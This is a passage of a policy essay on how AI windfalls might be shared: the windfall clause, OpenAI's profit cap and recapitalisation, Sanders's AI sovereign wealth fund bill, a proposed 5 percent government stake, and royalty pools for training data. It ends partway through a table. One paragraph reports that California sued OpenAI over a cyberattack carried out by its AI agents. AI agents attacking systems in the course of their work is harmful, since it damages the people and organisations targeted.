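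Share buybacks don't reduce a company's profit for the year, because accountants treat them, like dividends, as payments to owners and not as costs. The risk is that the company hands its cash to shareholders before the distributor's bill arrives. Delaware companies can pay dividends only from what remains after their liabilities. A binding debt to the distributor counts as a liability, so it gives protection that a pledge without legal force would not.

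Reinvestment reduces the payment by reducing profit. If the example company spent another $300 billion on research in its windfall year, its profit would fall to $1.2 trillion and its payment from $70.8 billion to $10.8 billion. The owners would in effect get the research at a 20 percent discount. Often this only postpones the payment, since successful research raises later profits. But a developer could postpone it for a long time by training ever larger models, which is the kind of work that drives a race.

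The 2020 report warns against rules that reward unnecessary spending, but it leaves the accounting rules to be worked out later. With profit defined as income before tax, a non-cash charge like the one behind most of Anthropic's recent net loss would reduce what a company owed. A trigger based on market value would avoid much of this problem, because investors include valuable research in what they think a company is worth.

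A later board can change a promise that exists only in company policy, and with shareholders' votes it can usually change the company's charter, but it can't cancel a contract by itself. So the clause should require the distributor's consent to any amendment. Even then, a company approaching a windfall has a strong incentive to offer the distributor money now in exchange for easier terms. The one exit O'Keefe and colleagues wanted was for a fair global tax on AI profits to replace the clause, with an independent body judging whether a particular tax qualified.

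The hardest problem is that a company that owes a windfall payment would, by definition, be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend the distributor in court, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe's group propose choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcement, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. They concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. Early payments would at least establish a habit of paying, but under the illustrative brackets, payments begin at a profit of $120 billion. Paying a few million dollars a year from the day of signing would test the arrangement much sooner.

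### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI had tried something close to a windfall clause a year before the report came out. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

The cap was binding because it was part of the investors' terms, but the nonprofit was best placed to enforce it. The cap also made it harder to raise more money. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly had a claim on about 49 percent of the profits, according to The Decoder. OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped the plan in 2025 after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California (Delaware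 Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In a May 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was meeting its legal obligations and dismissed the arguments of a petition against the plan.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, which replaced its owners' existing claims with new ones. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. All owners now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. At closing, the Foundation held 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

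The Foundation's directors approved the exchange unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. The Foundation gave up most of an extreme windfall in return for a large share of a moderate success, so whether the trade was good for the public depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put $100 billion into the example company under a cap of 20 times their money, so that the first $2 trillion went to them and everything else to a charity. At the ordinary year's value of $2 trillion, the charity would get nothing under the cap, while a 26 percent stake would be worth $520 billion. At the windfall year's $30 trillion, the charity would get $28 trillion under the cap, while the stake would be worth $7.8 trillion. The charity does better with the cap once the company is worth more than about $2.7 trillion. OpenAI's own threshold would depend on the caps it had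 agreed with each investor, but above it the Foundation would likewise have done better under the caps.

A warrant, which is a right to receive shares later, returns some of the windfall to the OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation will receive additional shares, and the number will grow with the price. The company was worth about $500 billion at closing, so the Foundation would receive shares only if the company were worth more than roughly $5 trillion, assuming the number of shares stayed the same. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" without giving a number.

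At the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times* and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. In the eight months to early December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out hundreds of millions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

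Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the OpenAI Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health research and protection against the risks of AI, without a deadline. Private foundations in the United States must generally pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year. That would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is not legally a private foundation. It also cannot easily sell its OpenAI shares while the company is unlisted. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026.

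### Who can hold OpenAI to the new terms

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole power to appoint and remove directors. This control is separate from its 26 percent stake, so the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, or keep them and give up control.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the recapitalisation closed, also gives the Foundation other powers. While the Foundation holds the Class N shares, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. The company must also provide the Foundation with staff, research and AI models free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

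On safety, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not join the board.

California can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the state's power over future changes is mostly a right to advance notice. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, a weakening of its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. An attorney general who objected would have to use that time to go to court under general charity law. The memorandum protects the public's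 control rights in much more detail than its financial interest, and it sets no minimum for the Foundation's shareholding or for how much the Foundation must give away.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained similar commitments in exchange for not objecting. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". An official elected by a state of about a million people is therefore one of the few who can enforce humanity's claim on OpenAI. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of mission failed (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*).

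The Foundation is the obvious party to defend the public's interest, but at closing all of its directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. One more was due to leave that board within a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* also saw many ways the company could end up in charge.

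The overlap between the two boards is a serious weakness, though it does not prove failure, since directors who sit on both might restrain the company privately. But it makes the 2025 exchange a poor precedent for anyone hoping a contract will hold a later board to its promise. OpenAI's profit cap was binding, and it disappeared because the nonprofit entitled to the profits above the cap agreed to give them up. The company would at least have had to persuade a distributor that shared no directors with it.

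In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents, also naming the Foundation as a defendant. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings the case under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which also apply to businesses without a charitable owner. The suit puts the attorney general in an odd position, because the office supervises the Foundation's charitable assets and any penalty the Foundation had to pay would come out of them.

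### Promises by founders

Founders can also promise their own money. Anthropic's co-founders have publicly pledged to give away most of their wealth. Such a pledge draws on shares, so it can pay out long before a windfall clause would. If a founder owned 2 percent of the example company and gave away half, the gift would be worth $20 billion in the ordinary year, when the clause pays nothing, and $300 billion in the windfall year. But the founder could give those shares away only once, while the clause would pay every year the windfall lasted.

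These promises vary in legal force. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the Giving Pledge, a nonbinding commitment by billionaires to donate more than half their wealth, with Founders Pledge, which binds entrepreneurs to donate a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. A public statement that names no recipient is weaker than either, because no particular charity can sue to enforce it. Even a binding promise to donate from a sale leaves the founder free to decide when, or whether, to sell.

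Anthropic has at least begun to pay for a related promise to match its employees' donations. Google, an encouraging older case, said when it went public in 2004 that it would devote about 1 percent of its equity and profits to philanthropy, and it followed through the next year.

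## Taking shares for the public

Founders can give away only the shares they own, and few companies will voluntarily give up a large stake. A government can require shares from every large developer at once, as Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill would, or negotiate for them one company at a time, as Sam Altman has been pressing for. Sanders wants a stake ten times as large as Altman has offered, with voting rights.

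### How the Sanders bill collects shares

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax companies in stock. It follows a design by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz in *Sharing the Algorithm*. Each company would issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold half of the total. If the example company had 10 billion shares worth $200 each, it would issue another 10 billion and give them to the Treasury for free. The business would be unchanged, so each share would be worth about $100, and someone who had owned 1 percent of the company would own half a percent.

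The company would have to match every class of share it has issued. Founders often hold a special class with extra votes, so this rule would give the public half the votes as well as half the value. At OpenAI, the Treasury would receive half of the Class N shares, which the OpenAI Foundation now uses to appoint the company's directors, so neither holder could outvote the other.

After the first payment, the tax would require a company to give the fund one share for every new share it issued, whether to raise money or to pay its staff. Suppose the example company, now with 20 billion shares at $100, wants $10 billion from new investors. It sells them 100 million shares and gives the fund another 100 million, which moves about $5 billion of value from the private owners to the fund. OpenAI would have owed the fund about another $2.6 billion in stock for its third-quarter pay in shares alone.

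The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, which is defined to include data centres, the chips and servers inside them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023. A company that only distributes or sells such a model counts too. There is no lower rate for companies just over the threshold, so a company whose AI sales rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half its shares. This gives companies near the threshold a reason to stay under it.

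Companies that also do other business, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI business, so that the public received half of only that business. Read literally, the rules would bar any company with another line of business from owning part of an AI company, so Microsoft would have to give up its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon its stake in Anthropic. They would also bar an AI company from sharing directors with any other kind of organisation, which would end the overlap between OpenAI's two boards. Ninety days is very little time for any of this. Google, for example, runs its models inside its search engine, and it isn't obvious which business would keep search.

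A company that paid too little would owe an extra amount calculated at 60 percent instead of 50. For the example company, that raises the number of new shares from 10 billion to 15 billion, enough to give the public a majority. The penalty for filing no return is only $1 million. A developer that moved abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders owned most of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States.

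### Who would vote the shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, housed in the Treasury, would manage the fund. The president would nominate its seven members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to the same party. One seat would go to a representative of labour, and others to people with experience of public investment funds, AI, privacy or national security. Members would serve for five years. They could own no AI shares and couldn't work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

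The commission would place as many directors on each company's board as its shares allow. Directors normally owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but the fund's directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it.

But the commission could not use its votes at competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. This is a normal antitrust precaution, but it could get in the way of safety. If the commissioners thought every developer should delay a dangerous kind of model, voting for the same delay at each company might break the rule.

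Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, compare the commission to the Federal Reserve and expect it to shield the fund from political pressure. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2025, President Trump dismissed members of several other federal commissions despite similar protection.

### Checking the $1,000

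Sanders's promise of more than $1,000 a year for each resident rests on an estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or $1,023 each for about 342 million residents. The claim is right, but the payment would drop below $1,000 if running the fund cost more than about $8 billion a year.

A half stake in the companies can be worth $7 trillion only if they are worth $14 trillion together. In the summer of 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. Half of their combined value is about $0.9 trillion, which would pay each resident $133 a year. The other $6 trillion would have to come mostly from chipmakers, data-centre owners and the AI businesses of companies like Google and Meta. The bill is therefore much more a tax on the whole AI supply chain than on the few laboratories that dominate the debate about it.

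Finding the cash is the harder problem. Sanders said it would come from the companies' dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Private owners would get half of those dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. The entire S&P 500 paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

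When a reporter asked what would happen if the companies made no profit, Sanders replied that the public couldn't lose, because "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*). The public would pay nothing for the shares, but a household that had come to rely on the payment would still lose out if it stopped. The payment isn't guaranteed in any case, because the bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, but Congress would still have to vote for the money and decide how to use it.

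### OpenAI's fund and the 5 percent stake

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had made its own proposal for a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI, including people who own no investments, though the company describes the paper's ideas as "early and exploratory". Altman asked for a meeting with Sanders in June, but it ended without agreement. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that, according to Sanders's staff, Altman accepted none of the senator's main points, including a share large enough to give the public decision-making power.

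In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had raised the idea of giving the government 5 percent of the company. The talks were at an early stage, though OpenAI had first approached the White House more than a year before (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). With OpenAI valued at $852 billion, the stake was worth $42.6 billion. If it paid out 5 percent annually, each American would get a little over $6 a year. Altman's idea was for the other leading developers to give 5 percent too, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

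President Trump said that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them for Trump Accounts, the savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. At the end of August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that the White House had published no details as of July. No agreement appears to have followed by early December.

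Other developers have not backed Altman's plan. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was not taking part. Anthropic had itself listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among possible policies, and Amodei has also suggested universal capital accounts, which would give each person an investment account. The fund that Anthropic announced in October gives the government no role. Elon Musk has called for a "universal high income" paid by federal cheque, which would not require him to give up any shares.

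Sanders's bill, now numbered S. 4825, had no cosponsors when he introduced it. Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### What each stake would pay

The table applies both sizes of stake to the example company, with a 5 percent yearly payout shared among 342 million people.

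| | Value of a 5 percent stake | Yearly payment per resident | Value of a 50 percent stake | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | $100 billion | $15 | $1 trillion | $146 |
| Windfall year | $1.5 trillion | $219 | $15 trillion | $2,193 |
| Loss-making year | $50 billion | $7 | $500 billion | $73 |

These payments depend on the company's market value, but the cash for them comes from its profit. In the ordinary year, a fund with half the shares would owe the public $50 billion. If the company paid out its entire $40 billion profit as dividends, the fund would receive $20 billion, enough to pay each person $58. In the windfall year, the company earns 5 percent of its market value, so the dividends would just cover the payments if it reinvested nothing. In the loss-making year, there would be no profit to pay from.

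The fund could close the $30 billion gap in an ordinary year by selling 3 percent of its holding. If it did so every year and the company's value didn't change, the fund's stake would shrink from 50 percent to about 37 percent after ten years.

### Why shares instead of cash

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that most taxes come too late for a company like OpenAI, which may lose money for years while its owners grow rich. A tax paid in shares collects part of that wealth at once. It also reaches the company's worldwide business and can apply to organisations that pay no income tax. Large companies issue shares routinely, so paying the tax would be simple. Most of the cost would fall on shareholders, who can afford it.

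Taking shares also has a practical advantage over a cash tax on a company's value. To levy the tax, a government has to decide what the company is worth, and owners of an unlisted company will argue for a low figure. A government that takes half the shares gets half the company, whatever it is worth.

They also present the tax as compensation, because developers trained their models on public writing, images and conversation, often without asking. I find this weaker than the argument about revenue. The fund would pay a novelist whose books were in the training data the same as someone who has never published anything. That makes sense if developers owe the public as a whole, but it would do little to satisfy an author with a particular grievance.

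### Votes or money only

Sanders said his bill would go further than Altman's idea because it would give the public "the ability to stand up and say no". Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that owners learn about a company's plans earlier than regulators do and can act before harm occurs. They expect a negotiated deal to produce non-voting shares, or just a contractual share of revenue.

A voting stake of 5 percent would not change much by itself. At OpenAI it would elect no directors, since only Class N shares can do that. Elsewhere it would make the government one of several large shareholders, though the government could still raise questions and rally the others. The section on conditions covers whether such votes have changed companies' behaviour.

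In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz wanted a rate high enough to give the public a real voice and compensate workers and creators, but low enough to discourage little private investment. They left the exact figure to politics. They envisaged no controlling interest and did not originally recommend giving the public half of the votes. They have nonetheless supported Sanders's bill.

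The government could also take veto rights without a financial stake, as it did with its golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it block plant closures and certain other decisions.

### New shares or existing ones

Issuing new shares spreads the cost evenly across all owners, and nobody has to agree to sell. The American Action Forum objects that the bill would override company bylaws and the board and shareholder votes that new shares normally require.

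A government can also buy existing shares at the market price, which respects those votes. But because it pays that price, the public gains only if the shares later do better than investors expected. If a shareholder such as a founder donates shares, the public pays nothing and the donor bears the cost.

Sanders's bill bars companies from paying with shares they have bought back. Otherwise the example company could spend, say, $100 billion of its cash on its own stock and give those shares to the Treasury. The public would own part of a company with $100 billion less cash.

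Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered a less disruptive alternative to separating whole companies, in which a developer could put its AI into a new subsidiary and give the public shares in the subsidiary. They warned that the parent could then manipulate the subsidiary's value, for example by charging it too much for computing power, with no other outside shareholders to object. The bill's strict separation solves this problem but breaks up some of the largest companies in the world.

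### Law or contract

Bearer-Friend and Polcz call a voluntary deal, in which companies offer the president shares and he stalls regulation, "simply another form of corruption". They doubt that the shares would be free, because the public would never learn what he had promised in return. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026), they call the approach a mistake and a tax the solution.

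This concern has some merit even if nobody behaves corruptly. Officials would negotiate each deal in private, each company could get different terms, and a later administration could sell the shares back or give up the rights attached to them. OpenAI's profit cap ended in much the same way, with the consent of the party that held the claim. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also tell companies that a law would protect them from sudden demands, citing the government directives that forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline in 2026.

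However, a law isn't permanent either. A later Congress could abolish the fund or spend it, though it would have to do so in public. The government and a company can sign a contract now, and the company would then have little ground to challenge it in court. The two approaches also differ less than they seem to, since the voluntary stakes may need an act of Congress too. That act could set the terms for every company and require the government to publish them. This would answer much of the objection to secrecy, but it wouldn't settle whether 5 percent is enough.

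### Selling or holding

A public fund gives up votes when it sells shares. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed that the fund should not trade its shares but could borrow against them. Later, writing about the much larger stake Sanders proposed, they said the fund could regularly sell some shares without losing its influence. They have a point, since the fund would probably still be the example company's largest shareholder with 37 percent after ten years of sales, but it could no longer block decisions alone.

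Roll Call reported that the fund wouldn't be allowed to sell, but the text bars only payouts that require a sale. This leaves room for the commission to sell for other reasons, such as reducing risk.

Risk is the main argument for selling. The fund would own shares in one industry, at a time when American shares were historically expensive, as the Congressional Research Service points out. If the boom ended, payments to households would fall just as the wider economy suffered. The argument for keeping AI shares is that they could insure the public against job losses. If AI replaces a great many workers, wages and the taxes on them would fall while AI companies' profits rose, so a fund of AI shares would pay most in the situation people fear. A diversified fund would give weaker insurance against job losses but better protection if AI disappointed investors.

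Bearer-Friend and Polcz also considered giving shares directly to individuals. People would notice the benefit more, but millions of small shareholders rarely vote together, so they would have little influence over the companies.

### The constitutional objections

The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill in court. They could argue that it takes private property, for which the Constitution requires the government to pay fair value. If the courts agreed, the government would have to pay $7 trillion for the shares it had meant to collect as a tax.

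Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that issuing new shares dilutes existing shares without taking any of them. Congress can also tax without compensation, and a tax need not be in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax assessed in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The Court regarded shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and the two professors argue that corporate stock is one too.

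They concede that no court has tested this for shares. The reply is stronger for Nvidia, whose shares trade publicly, than for a company with no public market for its stock. Courts also look at whether a levy falls on a broad group, whether it targets a particular piece of property and whether the money has a special purpose. Sanders's tax applies to all companies above a threshold, which helps, but it requires one specific asset from each of them and pays into a dedicated fund. A court might also note that half the votes in a company have a value that cash can't replace.

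The second argument is that this is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. A tax on companies concentrated in a few states could hardly meet that rule. The bill calls the tax an excise on AI activity, and Congress doesn't have to divide excises that way. But the amount owed depends on how many shares a company has issued, not on how much AI it sells. Bearer-Friend and Polcz themselves expect people to see it as a property tax in economic effect. They reply that nobody knows exactly how far the rule extends.

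### What the tax would do to investment

A one-time tax on existing companies can't undo the investment that built them, and it would discourage very little new investment if investors believed it would never be repeated. The bill would give them reason to doubt this, because it would also tax every later issue of shares and every new company that crosses the threshold.

In the earlier example, ten laboratories cost $10 billion each, and investors expect one to succeed and return $120 billion. The nine failures would probably never reach $200 million in sales, and the fund would bear none of their losses. If the fund took half of the winner's shares, the investors would get back only $60 billion of the $100 billion they had put in, so they wouldn't invest. If it took 5 percent, they would get back $114 billion, and most would still invest.

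Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that their tax would reduce investment and slow AI progress, but they consider this a smaller danger than the harms AI is already doing. They think the prospect of profit would still attract investment despite the tax, and that existing tax breaks favour AI. Their argument is more convincing at a rate of 5 or 10 percent than at 50.

Sanders could reduce the problem by having the fund pay for its half of any later share issue at the same price as everyone else. In the earlier example, the fund would contribute $5 billion of the $10 billion the company wanted, and no value would pass from the private owners. But the fund, which already struggles to pay the public, would need still more cash.

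The American Action Forum also warns that a government shareholder might slow innovation and protect established companies. The bill bans using the fund for bailouts, which would remove one kind of favouritism, but regulators could still favour a company in which the public held shares.

### Where Alaska and Norway got their money

Sanders cites as precedents Alaska and Norway, which have each turned oil into a large public fund. According to Thomson Reuters, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that those governments saved money from resources they already owned or controlled. The sponsors answer in the bill's findings that AI is a public resource because it derives its value from humanity's "collective intelligence". This is more a moral claim than a legal one, because no government owns human knowledge as Alaska owns much of its oil. The American fund would therefore have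 to take its capital from private owners.

Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and similar income in a permanent fund. The fund has paid residents a dividend since 1982 and is now worth $91 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 in 2026. The section on data dividends covers how these payments affect people's lives.

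Norway puts the state's oil revenue, including taxes and income from the state's own share of the fields, into a fund that invests only abroad. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund's value a year through the ordinary budget, not through payments to individuals. This protects Norwegians from a fall in the oil price, while a fund made entirely of AI shares would leave anyone already dependent on the AI industry more exposed to a downturn in it.

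The closest Norwegian parallel to Sanders's plan is the state's two-thirds stake in Equinor, the national oil company, which Norway holds separately from its sovereign wealth fund. The US government could similarly keep some AI shares for their voting rights and invest the dividends elsewhere.

Sanders could also borrow Alaska's longer averaging period. Both plans pay out 5 percent of the fund's average value, but Alaska averages over five years and Sanders's bill over twelve months. If the example company's value halved for a year, the bill's payment would halve from $146 to $73. Under Alaska's method, it would fall by only a tenth, to about $132.

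### What people told pollsters

In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults by the research firm Verasight, 69 percent supported transferring half the stock of the largest AI companies to a publicly controlled fund. Support was 64 percent when the question linked the idea to Sanders. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) describes the proposal but doesn't quote the question, and the wording could matter a good deal. Support would probably be higher if the question mentioned a free stake for the public than if it mentioned lower investment or lower retirement savings, which often include shares in these companies.

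About 81 percent of the same respondents wanted government to have the power to block risky AI systems, but only 30 percent trusted it more than the leading developers to decide whether a model was safe.

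## Setting up a royalty pool for training data

Unlike a public stake in AI companies, which benefits everyone equally, a royalty pool pays only the owners of works. The idea comes from music, where a radio station can't negotiate with every songwriter. Instead, it pays a collecting society one fee for a blanket licence to its whole catalogue, and the society divides the fee among its members. Societies in Germany and Sweden now offer similar licences to AI companies, American publishers have begun to, and an Indian government committee has proposed a compulsory version.

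### Who has to pay

Developers need a legal reason to pay into a pool, and the usual one is copyright. STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and music publishers, argues that training copies a work in order to analyse it, and that this requires the owner's permission. American developers reply that training is fair use, an exception to copyright that requires neither permission nor payment. If the courts agree with them, an American pool would have to rely on goodwill or a new law.

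A developer could also train its models in a country with lenient rules. GEMA, the German music society, addresses this by charging every generative AI service on the German market, wherever its models were trained (GEMA's *Two components*). The charge is on the music a system produces, so it also applies to developers that trained their models years ago.

Home taping was a harder problem for lawmakers because nobody could see who was copying what. In 1965 Germany began charging the makers of tape recorders, who passed the cost on to buyers, and collecting societies distributed the money to copyright owners. Owners were paid without having to catch anyone, but they couldn't forbid the copying. An AI levy could work the same way, with a charge on every AI service or every AI chip.

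The American version shows how such a levy can fail. A 1992 law put a 2 percent royalty on digital audio recorders. Seven years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was not a recorder under the law, partly because it took its music from a computer and the law did not cover computers. People kept copying music, mostly on machines not subject to the royalty.

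A pool that charged only for training could also lose its source of revenue. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 such deals, finds training becoming less common in them. Publishers increasingly sell the right to look up their articles when a user asks a question, which a developer needs every day.

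### The rate

GEMA asks for 30 percent of a service's "net income". This includes subscription fees, so it appears to mean revenue, not profit. A service that earns little would owe a minimum that rises with the amount of music it generates. If someone later streams the generated music or plays it in a shop, GEMA wants the owners to receive at least what human-made music would have earned them.

That rate might suit a company that sells only generated songs, but the example company sells a general model trained on text, images, code and music. At 30 percent of revenue, it would owe $60 billion in an ordinary year, when its profit is $40 billion. If the owners of text, images and code each asked for as much as the musicians, the four claims would total 120 percent of revenue.

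American radio is a more modest benchmark. BMI, one of several music societies that stations pay, charges 2.20 percent of revenue from 2026 through 2029, according to Radio Ink's *ASCAP Posts Record Results For 2025 After RMLC Settlement*. Publishers hope for far more. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, reports an estimate by the analytics firm Mather Economics that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. At those rates, OpenAI would have owed between $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026, on top of its $10.9 billion operating loss. Developers are unlikely to agree to that voluntarily, and a court or legislature would have to be very sure of the estimate to impose such rates.

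The first royalty rate may last a long time. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the prices and deal structures now emerging will be hard to change.

### Who collects

A collector has to find the owners, which is difficult even with good records. In 2018 Congress created a compulsory blanket licence for songs on American streaming services, and the Copyright Office chose the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) to run it. The MLC has data on more than 52 million songs, according to its *January 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026). Its *February 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026) reported that staff had matched nearly 84 percent of the latest royalties to songs, and that the collective had paid out $58.6 million of the $78.1 million it collected.

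Under the 2018 law, unclaimed money eventually goes to the known owners by market share, so publishers with large, well-documented catalogues gain when other owners' paperwork is missing. Streaming services at least report which recordings they played, but AI developers often can't or won't say which works they trained on, and most web pages carry no owner's identification number.

Collecting royalties also costs money. GEMA kept 10 percent of online royalties until this year and plans to keep 7 percent from 2027, according to its *Significantly higher royalties for music creators*.

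The RSL Collective, an American nonprofit, tackled the identification problem first by publishing Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a website state its terms in code that a developer's software can read. The site can ask for credit, a fee each time a program downloads a page, or a fee each time an AI system uses the page in an answer (Creative Commons, *Integrating Choices in Open Standards*, 2025). In November 2026 the group renamed itself the Internet Licensing Collective and began licensing for more than 3,000 media brands and publishers (Schwartz, *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*, 2026).

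Its first customer is Yahoo, which pays a blanket fee for its AI search engine, Scout. The fee is a percentage of revenue, and the percentage rises as revenue grows. Neither side has disclosed the amount. Yahoo publishes news itself and helped develop the standard, so the deal is weak evidence that reluctant developers will sign.

### Dividing the money by counting

Before a royalty pool pays for individual works, it has to split the money between groups with competing claims. A song's composition and recording, for example, usually have different owners. Udio, a music generator, has moved from lawsuits to licences. CMU (2026), a music business publication, found it unclear how the money from Udio would be divided among the different uses of music before it reached individual works.

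Authors may also receive less than the companies that own their rights. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes this problem under European law, where a training fee goes to the rights holder, often a publisher or record label. A law can guarantee authors a portion. The American recorder royalty reserved a third of the money for songs and two thirds for recordings, and most of the performers' share went to them directly rather than through their labels.

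The simplest way to divide what remains is to pay the same amount for each work. STIM shares its training fees this way among all the works in a licence. The shares are easy to calculate, and anyone can check them. But this is crude for text, since a novel would earn the same as a forum post. Paying by the word would give the novelist more but would also reward padding.

The Internet Licensing Collective counts uses of publishers' work. Deck (2026) quotes an example in which checking a fact against a publisher's article might earn the publisher less than an AI answer that displays detailed election results and credits the Associated Press. Counting uses works when a system looks up a page and leaves a record, but not for training, because a model draws on everything it learned at once.

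### Dividing by contribution

Dividing the pool by contribution would pay owners according to how much their works improved the model, but one owner's contribution depends on what the others have supplied. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953, accounts for this by considering every order in which the owners could join one at a time. An owner's value is the average amount by which their works improve the model when they join.

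In symbols, owner *i*'s value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of owners, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out owner *i*, including the empty group. The number of owners in the group is |S|, and v(S) is what the model would be worth if the developer trained it only on that group's works. The first bracket is the fraction of all joining orders in which the owners in S, and no others, come before owner *i*. The second bracket is the value owner *i* adds to the group. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

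Suppose a developer licenses the archives of two newspapers, the Courier and the Gazette, and of a medical journal publisher. It earns $100 million with all three. It would earn $60 million with either newspaper alone and $30 million with the journals alone. With both newspapers but no journals, it would earn only $70 million, because the newspapers cover mostly the same events. With either newspaper and the journals, it would earn $90 million.

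Three owners can join in six orders. The Courier adds $60 million in the three orders where it comes before the Gazette and $10 million in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, $35 million. The Gazette's value is also $35 million, and the journals' is $30 million because they add that amount in every order. The three values add up to the full $100 million, as Shapley values always do.

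| Owner | Articles | Share by count | Shapley share | Revenue lost if this owner alone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
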